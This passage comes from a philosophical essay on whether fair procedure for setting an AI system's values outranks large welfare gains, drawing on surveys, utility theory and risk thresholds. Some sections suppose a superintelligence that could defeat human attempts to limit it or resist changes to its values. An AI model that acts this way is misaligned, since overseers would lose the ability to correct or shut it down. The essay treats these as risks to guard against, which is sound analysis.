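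In reply to the worry that democracy would slow AI down, Ovadya and colleagues admit that democratic processes can be very slow, but think investment in better ones could change this. They also suggest that a public decision can help a company that is stuck because its staff and outside interests disagree. That is plausible, though they don't measure how often such a decision would save more time than it took.

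### Who makes the estimate

In the early-release case, the benefit of a million life-years is stipulated. In practice, someone has to estimate it, and that will often be the developer, who profits from an early release and would also judge how serious the procedural flaw is.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises this problem in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He suggests that the culture and financial interests of AI companies shape how people discuss the technology's benefits, and so whether those benefits seem worth a loss of freedom. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay on Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom fears that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has strong motives to push ahead, probably glory and ambition more than profit, and that Bostrom's argument will encourage him.

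An estimate can be right even if the person making it has a motive to exaggerate. Bostrom states his assumptions, so anyone can change them and see how the results change, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But in his model, a day's delay loses each person almost nothing if the risk of catastrophe is about 19 percent, and 25 days of life if it is about 5 percent. A developer can easily believe in good faith that the risk is the lower of the two. Outsiders with no stake in the release should therefore estimate both the benefit and the risk. Some people may prefer a rule that ignores such estimates altogether. That rule would guard against biased judges, but it wouldn't show that procedure matters more than any benefit.

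Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. This procedural standard is demanding, but it has force because the patient in Bostrom's comparison, who chooses risky surgery for a fatal heart disease, consents to the operation, while most of humanity would have no say in the launch. Launching superintelligence without asking would be a grave procedural failing, even if the developer's estimate of the benefits were correct. But a developer that had won that majority's agreement and then cut the last day of a consultation on details would have met Haggstrom's standard.

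### Can anyone undo the choice?

A procedural flaw matters less if people can correct it later. A developer could release its system on time, read the last day's comments the following week and then change the system's values. This would give the public nearly everything option F offers and patients nearly everything option S offers. The early-release case allows only those two options, but a real developer should look for a compromise like this before choosing between them.

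Several proposals would make corrections easier. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri recommends setting regular dates for amending an AI's rules and giving people a right to petition for changes, with the people in charge required to respond. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a public decision could bind a company for a set period, such as two years. If the rules on what a chatbot says about elections turn out badly, the public could replace them, but it couldn't undo an election the rules had already distorted.

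Deaths during a delay are permanent, which is a reason to accept a flaw that is easy to repair and fix it afterwards. That reason is much weaker when the flaw removes people's ability to make repairs.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the sceptical view that alignment is the only challenge people need to prepare for now, since an aligned superintelligence could solve the others. For value-setting, this would mean building the system safely first and making the process fairer afterwards. That might work if the first set of values left the public able to demand changes. But if the system obeyed only one company, or resisted any change to its values, there might be no opportunity to make the process fairer later.

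### Power that nobody can check

Sparrow's main argument explains why a flaw in who controls a very powerful AI is serious. It draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, particularly Philip Pettit's work. In this tradition, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes still isn't free, because the master could stop him at any time.

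Sparrow applies this to a "friendly" superintelligence, one that cares about people and treats them well. If it could overrule human choices at will, people would live like the pets of a kind owner. Sparrow argues that it would be a dictator even if it interfered only in people's interests, because power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can challenge its decisions and, in the end, stop them. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit it, in which case people would have no such check.

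It wouldn't help much if the machine never wanted to harm anyone, since it still could. Sparrow allows that a machine designed to be unable to act against human interests might leave people free. But he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and adds that fixed motives would be dangerous if they rested on a mistaken idea of what people need. He concludes that if research might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all.

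Sparrow is writing about the power of the machine, but the argument extends naturally to a company that alone controls a superintelligence and can change its values at will, because everyone else would then depend on the company's goodwill. Even if the company chose excellent values that most people would also have chosen, people would have no way to resist if it later changed them. On this argument, the lack of control is itself the harm, even when the results are good.

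But Sparrow holds a weighted view, with a very high weight on freedom. He says that the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed" to justify accepting domination, and that there might be some circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

The argument also doesn't cover minor flaws. Sparrow quotes Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another "to the extent that" it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, so domination comes in degrees. Cutting one day from a consultation gives the developer hardly any more power. Under both option S and option F, it can ignore the comments or rewrite the system's values later. If both options end with a superintelligence that nobody can stop, the full consultation leaves people just as dominated as the shorter one. They would need lasting powers to appeal, change the system's values and shut it down.

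Cutting even one day from a consultation can be a grave flaw. Suppose the public was due to vote on the last day of the ninety-day consultation on whether to keep the power to shut the system down. A developer that cancelled that day might take away the public's only chance to keep control.

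## Do people treat fair procedure as beyond price?

Rawls's last defence of putting liberty first was that it might fit the deepest convictions of a democratic society. Whether people hold such convictions is partly an empirical question, and polls suggest that they do. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) cites surveys in which over 90 percent of respondents in almost every country prefer democracy to alternatives such as military rule. But respondents give up nothing by stating this preference, so several experiments have asked people to choose between free elections and other things they want, such as a higher income.

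### How a survey can put a price on elections

In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe two invented options, vary several features of each at random, and ask people which they prefer. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can work out from many answers how much each feature matters on its own.

Adserà, Arenas and Boix surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States in the winter of 2021–22. Each person saw seven pairs of invented societies, chose one from each pair, and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed in six features: whether they had free elections for the national government, the respondent's own income, the average income, inequality, public health insurance, and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026)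 describes a larger version they ran in eight countries in spring 2025. The larger version added a seventh feature, how often people are afraid to walk alone at night, and offered a much wider range of incomes.

To get a price, the researchers divide the effect of elections by the effect of income:

price of elections = effect of having elections ÷ effect of one extra average income

In the 2025 survey, when two societies differed on elections, Americans chose the one with elections about 63 percent of the time and the other about 37 percent, a gap of 26 points. Extra income equal to the national average had an effect of 21 points. Dividing 26 by 21 gives about 1.25, so the average American would give up free elections for extra income of about 125 percent of the national average. One can do the same calculation with the ratings instead of the choices.

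| Country (2025 survey) | Income rise that offsets losing elections, from choices | The same, from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 196% of average income | 186% |
| United States | 125% | 110% |
| Mexico | 104% | 96% |
| South Africa | 96% | 70% |
| Philippines | 78% | 62% |
| India (urban) | 58% | 61% |
| Singapore | 43% | 49% |
| China (urban) | 26% | 31% |

In their summary, Adserà and colleagues put the Chinese price at a quarter of average national income and the American price at twice the average. The Chinese figure matches the table, but the American figure matches only if "twice" means a person's total income after the rise, because the rise itself is slightly more than one average income.

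The prices were higher in the earlier survey. Its ratings imply that incomes would have to rise by 168 percent of the average in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France to make up for a lack of elections. The two surveys differed in design, so the gap between them doesn't show that Americans came to care half as much about elections in three years. The earlier survey never offered anyone more than 1.25 times the average income, so the 219 percent figure is a straight-line extrapolation far beyond any income that respondents considered. The choices in that survey suggest an even higher price of four or five average incomes, because elections raised the chance of choosing a society by 40 to 50 percentage points and an extra average income raised it by only about 10. These prices are good evidence that people value elections highly, but the exact figures are unreliable.

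### A price for people who would never sell

The formula gives a finite price even for people who would refuse any offer. Suppose, for simplicity, that the invented societies either have elections or don't, and pay either one or two average incomes, and that every respondent ranks elections strictly first and uses income only to break ties. When two societies differ on elections, respondents always choose the one with elections, a gap of 100 points. When two societies differ on income, respondents always choose the richer one if the two tie on elections, and choose it half the time if they don't. Overall, they choose the richer one 75 percent of the time and the poorer one 25 percent, a gap of 50 points. Dividing 100 by 50 gives a price of two average incomes, which none of these people would accept.

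An average price therefore can't show that people hold a weighted view. Their individual choices are better evidence. If everyone ranked elections strictly first, they would always choose a society with elections over one without. In the 2025 survey, respondents chose the society with elections in about 74 percent of these comparisons in Argentina, 63 percent in the United States and 54 percent in China. Careless answers may explain some of the shortfall, but hardly all of it.

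These results are consistent with a minority who would not give up elections at any price. If a quarter of Americans always chose the option with elections and everyone else ignored elections, Americans would still choose that option about 63 percent of the time. Adserà and colleagues also estimate a price for each respondent, and half of the American estimates fall between 91 and 151 percent of average income. But they predict each person's price from the answers of people with similar characteristics, so someone who would never give up elections is assigned much the same price as similar people who would.

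The 2023 paper uses each person's own answers instead. Adserà and colleagues estimate that if two societies differed only in whether they held elections, about 75 percent of people would choose the one with elections. For a majority to choose the society without elections, it would have to raise incomes by about 400 percent in Brazil and France and 500 percent in the United States. Roughly a fifth of respondents lean slightly against elections, but the estimates for individuals are rough because each person gave only fourteen ratings. By the same method, about 40 percent of French respondents would dislike living in a richer country, even if they were richer themselves.

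A person who would refuse any sum of money to give up elections might still hold a weighted view. If extra wealth has only limited value to them, something other than money might persuade them. In the 2025 survey, the value of extra income leveled off. Moving from half the average income to the average raised a society's rating by about half a point, while moving from twice the average to two and a half times the average made hardly any difference.

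### Safety and smaller freedoms

People may be willing to give up fair procedure for safety. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* reports conjoint experiments in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. People in all six countries gave priority to living in a safe country with free and fair elections. Many would give up elections to avoid living in a dangerous society, but not to gain wealth or other goods.

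This pattern resembles the position of the hybrid theorists, who would set democracy aside to prevent a severe injustice but not to gain a benefit. It may also reflect the amount of wealth offered, because someone who turns down one level of wealth might accept a higher one. The eight-country survey also found that people would trade elections for safety, at very different rates. Americans' choices implied that they would accept losing elections in return for 46 more days in every 100 on which people felt safe walking at night. In China and Singapore, 15 more days would be enough. In Argentina it would take 98, which is close to the difference between a society where people never feel safe walking at night and one where they always do.

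Another conjoint experiment, from 2024, estimated how much extra income people in Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden would want in exchange for giving up each of several democratic principles. In every country they wanted the most for free and fair elections, from 60 percent of average income in Portugal to 197 percent in Sweden. They wanted much less for other principles. Spaniards wanted a 101 percent rise to give up elections but only 43 percent to give up parliament's oversight of the government. For Israelis the figures were 90 and 13 percent.

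Besides free elections, the experiment covered media freedom, the opposition's right to demonstrate, and whether the government obeys the courts and keeps to the law. In every country, it would take more money to win a majority for a society with none of these five protections than for one without free elections. In Sweden, it would take a rise of about 500 percent, compared with 300 percent for elections.

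People therefore seem to want less compensation for smaller losses of democracy, as we would expect on a weighted view. The results also give a reason to be careful with small losses, because a government that bought these protections one at a time might get all of them from people who would have refused to sell them together.

### Values that people call absolute

Psychologists call a value "protected" if a person says that no benefit could justify sacrificing it. *What's bad is easy* gives the example of a rule against eating genetically modified food, whatever the food is and however little it costs. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven experiments to test whether people stick to such claims.

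In the first, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as buying clothes from a factory that employs young children or removing dying patients' organs without their consent. In 57 percent of their answers, they called the action unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to try to think of benefits that would justify it, they could do so for about half of these answers, but they changed only about a tenth of these answers.

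A later experiment with 63 people had a clearer result. Some participants tried to think of exceptions on half of the issues. The share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 percent on those issues and stayed at about 46 percent on the others. People apparently don't look for exceptions to their principles unless asked.

The sixth experiment comes closest to the early-release case, because it set very unlikely harms against large benefits. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine they were US regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several wild species. The possible benefits ranged from cheaper American wheat to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. In just under a quarter of cases, people took an absolute position, usually that the wheat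 was acceptable only if it did no harm.

| Chance of harm, when the benefit is certain | Approval by people who had taken an absolute position | Approval by people who had not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

The numbers in the middle column would all be zero if these people had meant exactly what they told the researchers. But more than half of the absolute answers stayed the same even when the chance of harm was one in ten million. Some of the people who changed their answers may also have treated so small a chance as zero, and so never knowingly accepted a harm.

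The last experiment also varied the amount of harm. Its 52 participants answered questions about harms such as an act of illegal racial discrimination or the painful death of a dolphin in a net, with between 1 and 125 occurrences. People were more willing to accept a harm when there was less of it, even if they had said they would allow no chance of it. They accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time.

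Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This describes many of the answers well, but not those of the majority who still rejected the wheat at the lowest risk. The samples were small and mostly students, and none of the experiments asked about fair political procedure. But the experiments do show that a person who says no benefit could justify something may not have thought about very small harms or very large benefits. If someone tells a pollster that nothing could justify a less than fully fair consultation, we should ask them about the early-release case before concluding that they hold the strict ranking.

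Some people also doubt that their absolute values will ever conflict. In the fifth experiment, participants imagined being a US president who had to cut one of two programmes, such as civil rights enforcement and life-saving cancer surgery for the poor. When both programmes served values they had called absolute, participants usually thought it was not immoral to sacrifice one of them. In 23 percent of these cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, about twice as often as when neither value was absolute. Someone who holds both fair procedure and human life as absolute may likewise never have considered a case in which one day of comment would lead to a million deaths.

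### Preferences and moral judgments

Losing national elections altogether is a much more serious loss of fair procedure than losing one day of public comment. If many people would accept losing elections for some benefit, most of them would probably accept losing a day of public comment for some benefit too.

The surveys don't test this directly, though. They asked people which society they preferred, and someone might prefer a rich autocracy for the salary but still think its government has no right to rule. The surveys also offered respondents a higher income for themselves, whereas most of the benefits in the early-release case go to other people. A person who would be ashamed to give up free elections for a bigger salary might still think it right to shorten a consultation to save strangers' lives.

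How the surveys present the options may also affect people's answers. In experiments on decisions that harm some people, Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected their approval when they judged a decision on its own, but the total harm mattered instead when they judged two options together. Conjoint experiments always show two societies side by side, so they may make people seem more willing to give up elections than they would be if they judged a single society without them.

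Even perfect data on what people would accept wouldn't settle what is right, and Rawls's priority for liberty doesn't depend on what a majority would accept. But surveys are relevant if a defender of the strict ranking claims that people who care about democracy already believe in it. The choices in these experiments fit a view that gives elections heavy weight much better than they fit a strict ranking.

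How much people value elections also depends heavily on where they live. In the eight-country study, the respondent's country accounts for over half of the explained variation in this value, but only about 30 percent for income and safety. An appeal to shared convictions about democratic procedure is therefore weakest when a decision affects people in many countries, as choosing the values of a widely used AI system does.

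## What follows if procedural fairness comes in degrees?

The early-release case depends on one process being slightly less fair than another. If every process were simply fair or unfair, the lost day of comment would either leave the consultation fair, so the developer could choose option S for its benefits, or make it unfair, so the loss would no longer look trivial. If fairness comes in degrees, a loss of fairness can be arbitrarily small, and the strict ranking still puts avoiding it ahead of every benefit. The consequences of accepting this ranking depend on how small the losses and how large the benefits can get.

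### When a weighted sum gives the same ranking

Suppose that procedure scores can change only in steps of 0.001, and that no option can bring more than 1,000,000 extra healthy life-years. Give each option the total

k × L + W,

where L, W and k mean what they did in the early-release case. One step of procedure then adds 0.001k. If k is above 1,000,000,000, a single step adds more than 1,000,000, which is more than any difference in welfare could take away. The option with the fairer procedure always gets the higher total, and welfare decides when the procedure scores tie. This is exactly the lexical ranking. With k at two billion, for example, F gets 2,000,000,000 and S gets 1,999,000,000.

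In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a woman choosing a seat in a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. She wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. Multiplying the row number by 50, subtracting the column number and adding 1 gives each seat a score from 1 to 2,000, in exactly her order of preference. Moving back one row adds 50 points, which is more than the maximum of 49 she can gain by moving along a row.

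Within such limits, a person who puts procedure strictly first and a person who gives it an enormous weight will always make the same choices, but they might disagree if the limits changed. If a medical advance raised the largest possible benefit to ten million life-years, the lexical ranking would stay the same, but a weighted sum would need k above ten billion to match it. Someone who set k by judging how much fairness matters has no reason to raise it just because larger benefits have become possible.

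No value of k makes the weighted sum always agree with the lexical ranking unless benefits have a cap and losses of procedure have a smallest step. The early-release case showed that every k fails without the cap. Without a smallest step, some loss of procedure will be worth less than a million life-years, whatever k is. For example, if k is a trillion, half a millionth of a point is worth only 500,000 life-years. If a day of comment is worth 0.001 points, closing the consultation about 43 seconds early loses that much. The weighted sum would favour closing early to gain a million life-years, but the lexical ranking would forbid it.

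### Why a single score may not exist

A weighted sum is only one way of giving each option a single score. If procedure moves in steps of 0.001 but welfare has no cap, a curved formula still works:

1,000 × L + W / (1 + W).

The welfare part is always less than 1, and one step of procedure adds exactly 1. F scores 1,000 and S scores about 999.999999. A billion life-years would raise S only to about 999.999999999.

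This formula is harmless for ranking options, but it is a very strange measure of how much good each option does, because the first life-year would count for about a million times as much as the whole second million life-years. Smith objects to this way of modelling lexical priority because it places different value on the well-being of different people.

Economists call a score that matches a person's ranking a utility function. In 1954, Gerard Debreu showed that a lexical ranking has no utility function, not even a curved one, if both considerations can take every value on a continuous scale. Osborne and Rubinstein give a short proof. Let procedure and welfare each run from 0 to 1, and suppose that a utility function u exists.

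1. For any procedure score x, the option (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). Between these two numbers there is a gap.
2. Every gap between two numbers contains a fraction, that is, one whole number divided by another. Pick one fraction from the gap for each x.
3. If x is greater than y, then (x, 0) ranks above (y, 1), so the gap for x lies entirely above the gap for y. Different procedure scores therefore get different fractions.
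4. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every number between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so u cannot exist.

Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, found that a lexical ranking has a utility function exactly when the levels of every consideration before the last can be put in a list, even an infinite one.

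| Procedure score | Extra welfare | Does some weighted sum give the lexical ranking? | Does any single score give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | Has a cap | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed steps | Has no cap | No | Yes |
| Any fraction from 0 to 1 | Any amount | No | Yes |
| Any number from 0 to 1 | Any amount | No | No |

Debreu's result is a weak objection to putting procedure first. Real consultations differ in their counts of days, people and comments, which are all whole numbers, so a procedure score may never need a continuous scale. A ranking can also be consistent without a utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein show that a lexical ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. But if procedure is scored on a continuous scale, a defender of the lexical ranking can't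 explain it by saying that procedure is worth much more than welfare, because no common scale exists for comparing the two.

### The jump at zero

The lexical ranking also breaks a condition called continuity. Suppose option S, which is (0.999, 1,000,000), competes with slightly fairer options that bring no extra welfare. Options at (0.9991, 0), (0.99901, 0) and (0.999001, 0) all rank above S, as does any other fairer option, however small the difference. But S ranks above an option at (0.999, 0), because the two are equally fair and the million life-years break the tie. Dean proves in *Utility Maximization 2* that no continuous utility function can represent a ranking with a jump like this.

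Many people find this jump hard to accept in the early-release case. They expect that as a difference in fairness shrinks toward zero, the benefit it can outweigh shrinks too. A defender of the strict ranking has to say that it outweighs any benefit until the difference is gone.

The standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, includes a version of continuity for uncertain prospects. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be (1.000, 1,000,000), B be (1.000, 0) and C be (0.999, 0). Any chance of C pulls the gamble's average procedure score below 1.000, so the gamble ranks below B. With no chance of C, the gamble is just A, which ranks above B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B.

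The theory's three other axioms require the ranking to be complete, to be transitive, and to satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same extra prospect into two gambles doesn't change which is better. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that people who keep these three axioms and drop continuity can still compare gambles by expected utility. Each option then gets a list of numbers instead of one, and we compare the lists lexically. Ranking procedure strictly first has this form, with two numbers in each list, so it isn't incoherent.

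*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) applies Hausner's result to AI agents that make a series of decisions. It adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. To plan, an agent then needs both its probability of staying safe and its expected reward. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a large reward when the other route is safer, but pursues the reward when both routes are equally safe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) similarly proposes that an AI system give a shutdown instruction lexical priority over its other tasks.

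Smith doubts that every acceptable moral view must satisfy continuity, since many people think nobody should risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, however unlikely the harm. That is a fair defence of putting safety first if the unsafe outcome is a catastrophe. It is a much weaker defence of giving the last day of a consultation the same priority, because losing that day is not a severe harm.

### A thousand small losses

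Many people will want a compromise that is harder to maintain than it looks. They would shorten the comment period by a day to gain a million life-years, but would not abolish the whole procedure for any benefit.

Suppose that, from any starting point, some finite benefit can make up for losing 0.001 of procedural fairness. We can write each option as a pair, with its procedure score first and its extra welfare second, so a fully fair procedure with no extra welfare is (1.000, 0). Some benefit w1 makes (0.999, w1) at least as good as that, and some further benefit w2 makes (0.998, w1 + w2) at least as good as (0.999, w1). After a thousand such steps, the procedure score is 0, and the total benefit is finite because it is the sum of a thousand finite amounts. By transitivity, no procedural fairness with that benefit is at least as good as full procedural fairness without it.

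If each step takes a million life-years, the whole procedure takes a billion. If the number doubles at every step, the total has more than 300 digits, far more life-years than any world could contain. The total is still finite, so the conclusion holds, but nobody could ever act on it.

People who hold a weighted view can accept this conclusion. At k = 10 billion, the whole procedure is worth ten billion life-years, or about 15 months of good health for everyone alive. Most of the democratic theorists Halstead surveys already accept that people should abandon a democratic procedure to avoid severe injustice. The claim that a large enough benefit could also justify abandoning one goes further, but it isn't absurd.

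Anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny transitivity or name a step at which compensation stops. Without transitivity, a developer could approve each of a thousand cuts to its consultation and then judge that it should never have started cutting. Real preferences are often intransitive. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online questionnaire that asked people to compare nine holiday packages in pairs, and only 15 percent of about 1,300 responses were fully consistent. But they also say that people who notice such inconsistencies tend to be embarrassed and change their answers, which suggests that most people see an intransitive ranking as a mistake to correct.

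### Where could compensation stop?

Philosophers have studied similar breaks between kinds of goods. Derek Parfit, for example, compared a century of ecstasy with an endless life whose only good things were muzak and potatoes, and thought the century would be the better life. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) defines one good as strongly superior to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other, and as weakly superior if enough units of it are.

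We could fill the gap between Parfit's two lives with a long series of lives, each only slightly worse than the one before. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the good at the start of such a series is weakly superior to the good at the end, then some good in the series is weakly superior to the next one. The proof assumes only that the ranking is complete and transitive. If the ranking isn't complete, a slightly weaker break still has to occur somewhere in the series.

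This break can be milder than it sounds. In one of their examples, single items of three kinds are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and each extra item of the same kind adds half as much as the one before. Any number of 2-point items comes to less than 4, so one 5-point item beats them all. But enough 3-point items beat one 5-point item, since their total approaches 6, and enough 2-point items beat one 3-point item. So the best kind is strongly superior to the worst, but each kind is only weakly superior to the next. For example, it takes two 5-point items, worth 7.5, to beat any number of 3-point items.

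The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses a result of this kind to show that chain arguments don't refute lexical views in general. Even if enough of each good can replace one unit of the good above it, it doesn't follow that enough of the last good can replace one unit of the first, because replacing one item on its own may be a fair exchange even when replacing every item in a large collection is not.

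Someone who would give up the first 0.001 of procedural fairness for a million life-years has not said what would make up for losing another 0.001 once half of it is gone and the benefits have accumulated. Defenders of procedure can make this reply to a chain argument that generalizes from the first trade. But the chain above assumes that each loss is compensated, starting from where the last step ended, so its conclusion follows from transitivity. To resist it, defenders have to say that at some point no benefit would make up for a further loss.

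Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, say they disagree about how to interpret breaks between neighbouring goods. One option is to conclude that the supposed superiority was never real, and the other is to accept that a good can be weakly superior to another while being only slightly better. The second option doesn't help with procedure, because at the step where compensation stops, a single loss of 0.001 outweighs every possible gain in welfare. In the terms John Broome and Rabinowicz use in an appendix to the paper, procedure is superior to welfare relative to that point. So a person who wouldn't give up the whole procedure for any gain in welfare must rank procedure strictly above welfare for at least one point on the scale.

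Their appendix also suggests how to defend such a break. One consideration can be superior to another in some circumstances but not in others. For a person with hardly any food, nourishment may come before any amount of entertainment, but for a person with plenty, the order may be reversed. Likewise, fair procedure might take priority over any improvement in outcomes when people have very little of it, but be open to trade-offs against outcomes when they have a lot.

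Defenders of lexical priority can best respond by identifying a step at which something important happens. Suppose that a board of 1,001 people, all elected by the public, sets an AI system's values by majority vote. At each step, the public gives one seat to the developer in return for some benefit. The first seat makes little difference, but the 501st gives the developer a majority, so nobody else can stop its decisions. A defender can sensibly refuse that trade after accepting the first 500.

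This defence is good because selling the 501st seat is not a small loss of fairness. If we measured procedure by who controls the decisions, the score would drop sharply there. But the drop is less sharp than it looks, because a developer with 500 seats needs only one ally among the other 501 members. The defender must also claim that no benefit could justify selling the 501st seat, not even a cure for every disease. This is easier to believe than the same claim about a day of comment, but it is still very strong.

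Compensation might also stop because the total value of the benefits is limited. Suppose the whole procedure is worth 10 points, each step reduces that by 0.01, and all the wealth a society could ever gain is worth just under 4. Wealth can then make up for 399 steps but not 400. The defender can explain this without treating the 400th step as special, since it reduces the procedure's value by the same amount as every other step. Such a limit is plausible for money, as in Rawls's 1971 argument about wealth, but not for lives, because another year of healthy life doesn't become worth less to someone when many other people have already gained one.

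A strict proceduralist avoids all this by refusing the first exchange, and can even use the chain to argue for doing so. Anyone who would never trade away the whole procedure, however good the outcome, must either pick out a special point on the scale or refuse to trade away any part of it. But the weighted view doesn't need a special point either, because it allows any part of the procedure, or all of it, to be traded for a good enough outcome.

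### Do outcomes ever get a say?

Under lexical priority, outcomes only break ties in procedural fairness, and the more finely we measure fairness, the fewer ties there are. If fairness is scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, there are 1,001 possible scores, and two options with random scores would tie about once in a thousand comparisons. With nine decimal places, they would tie about once in a billion, so outcomes would almost never affect the ranking.

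People can also nearly always make a process a little fairer. A developer could keep its consultation open for another day, translate the questions into one more language, or phone some of the people who didn't reply. If each of these steps raises the procedure score and the score never reaches its maximum, there is always a fairer option than the one the developer is considering. The strict ranking then requires the developer to keep consulting forever. Fixing a finite list of options avoids this, since any finite list has a best member, as Osborne and Rubinstein prove. But the developer would still have to choose the fairest process on the list, however many people died while it ran.

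This danger is why Rawls wanted the first principle in a lexical order to have limited demands. He thought equal liberty could come first because a society can satisfy it and then turn to the next principle. If maximising welfare came first, a society would never reach the next principle, because there would always be more welfare to pursue. His later move to a "fully adequate" scheme of liberties fits this requirement.

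Fair procedure can meet Rawls's condition if it consists of definite requirements, such as letting everyone affected comment and requiring someone to answer the comments. It fails the condition if it is a score to be raised without limit, as in the early-release case. A defender of lexical priority could therefore treat small differences in fairness as ties, or count every process that meets a set standard as equally legitimate, though either change would weaken the priority of procedure over outcomes.

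The worry is also much less serious when the options share a procedure. A parliament choosing between two hospital plans uses the same vote whichever plan wins, so the plans tie exactly on procedure and members can choose the one that will save more patients. Similarly, once a public process has settled an AI system's values, engineers can compare two ways of training the system to follow them and use the one that works better. Outcomes stop affecting the decision mainly when people are choosing between procedures or deciding how long to keep improving one.

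## What if the procedural flaw is only a risk?

In the early-release case, the developer knows exactly how fair each option is, but no real developer knows this. The software that collects comments may have a fault, a translator may have garbled a question, and a panel chosen by lot may include nobody from some minority. If fair procedure comes strictly first, somebody has to decide how much risk of unfairness a developer may take.

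We can test possible answers on a new version of the case, again with invented numbers. Cutting the last day of comments is no longer unfair in itself, but it leaves the staff less time to check the software. A software fault could delete every comment from one country before anyone reads it, which would be a serious procedural wrong. The chance of this is 0.1 percent under option S and 0.01 percent under option F. S still brings a million extra healthy life-years.

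### No risk, any risk or a limit

Huemer describes three rules that a believer in strict priority might adopt. He builds on an argument in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), where Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (not the Martin Smith who wrote *How to Model Lexical Priority*) discuss moral rules that allow no exceptions. In their example, which Aboodi, Borer and Enoch restate in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, how likely must it be that the skier is innocent before shooting is wrong?

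The strictest rule allows no risk. Huemer objects that almost any act has some chance of being wrong in almost any way. Anything you do today might break a promise you have forgotten, so if breaking promises is always wrong and no risk is acceptable, everything you could do is wrong. Option F would also be wrong, because its risk is 0.01 percent. Under a milder rule, the developer must choose the option with the lowest risk. The developer would then choose F, but would have to reject it if another process had a risk of 0.009 percent, however many people died while the staff made the extra checks.

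The most permissive rule lets benefits count whenever the wrong is not certain, which is almost always. It permits S, but if the benefit is large enough, it also permits a process with a 99 percent chance of deleting the country's comments.

That leaves a limit, say 1 percent. No benefit can justify a risk above the limit, but a large enough benefit can justify one below it. Both S and F carry risks below it, so the developer may choose S for the life-years. This rule seems sensible for a single decision, but not when the developer has several to make.

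### How small risks add up

Suppose the developer makes two independent decisions about the AI system's values, and each has a 0.6 percent chance of a serious procedural wrong. Each passes the 1 percent limit. But the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is

1 − 0.994 × 0.994 = 0.012,

or about 1.2 percent, which is over the limit. The developer may make the first decision and may make the second, but may not make both.

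Huemer thinks this breaks a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do each of two things whether or not you do the other, then it is right to do both. A bomb-disposal officer might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. Cutting either wire is right only if she leaves the other alone, so her case doesn't break the principle. The developer's two decisions aren't connected in this way. One might concern medical advice and the other election news, and neither changes the risk or benefit of the other.

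Developers keep changing their systems' values after release, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec in 2025, so they can end up making many decisions. In the table, each revision is assumed to have an independent 0.1 percent chance of a serious wrong.

| Number of revisions | Chance of at least one serious wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | just under 1% |
| 11 | 1.1% |
| 52 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
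| 1,000 | 63% |

A developer that revised the values once a month would cross the limit in the eleventh month. The eleventh revision might be as careful as the first and do as much good.

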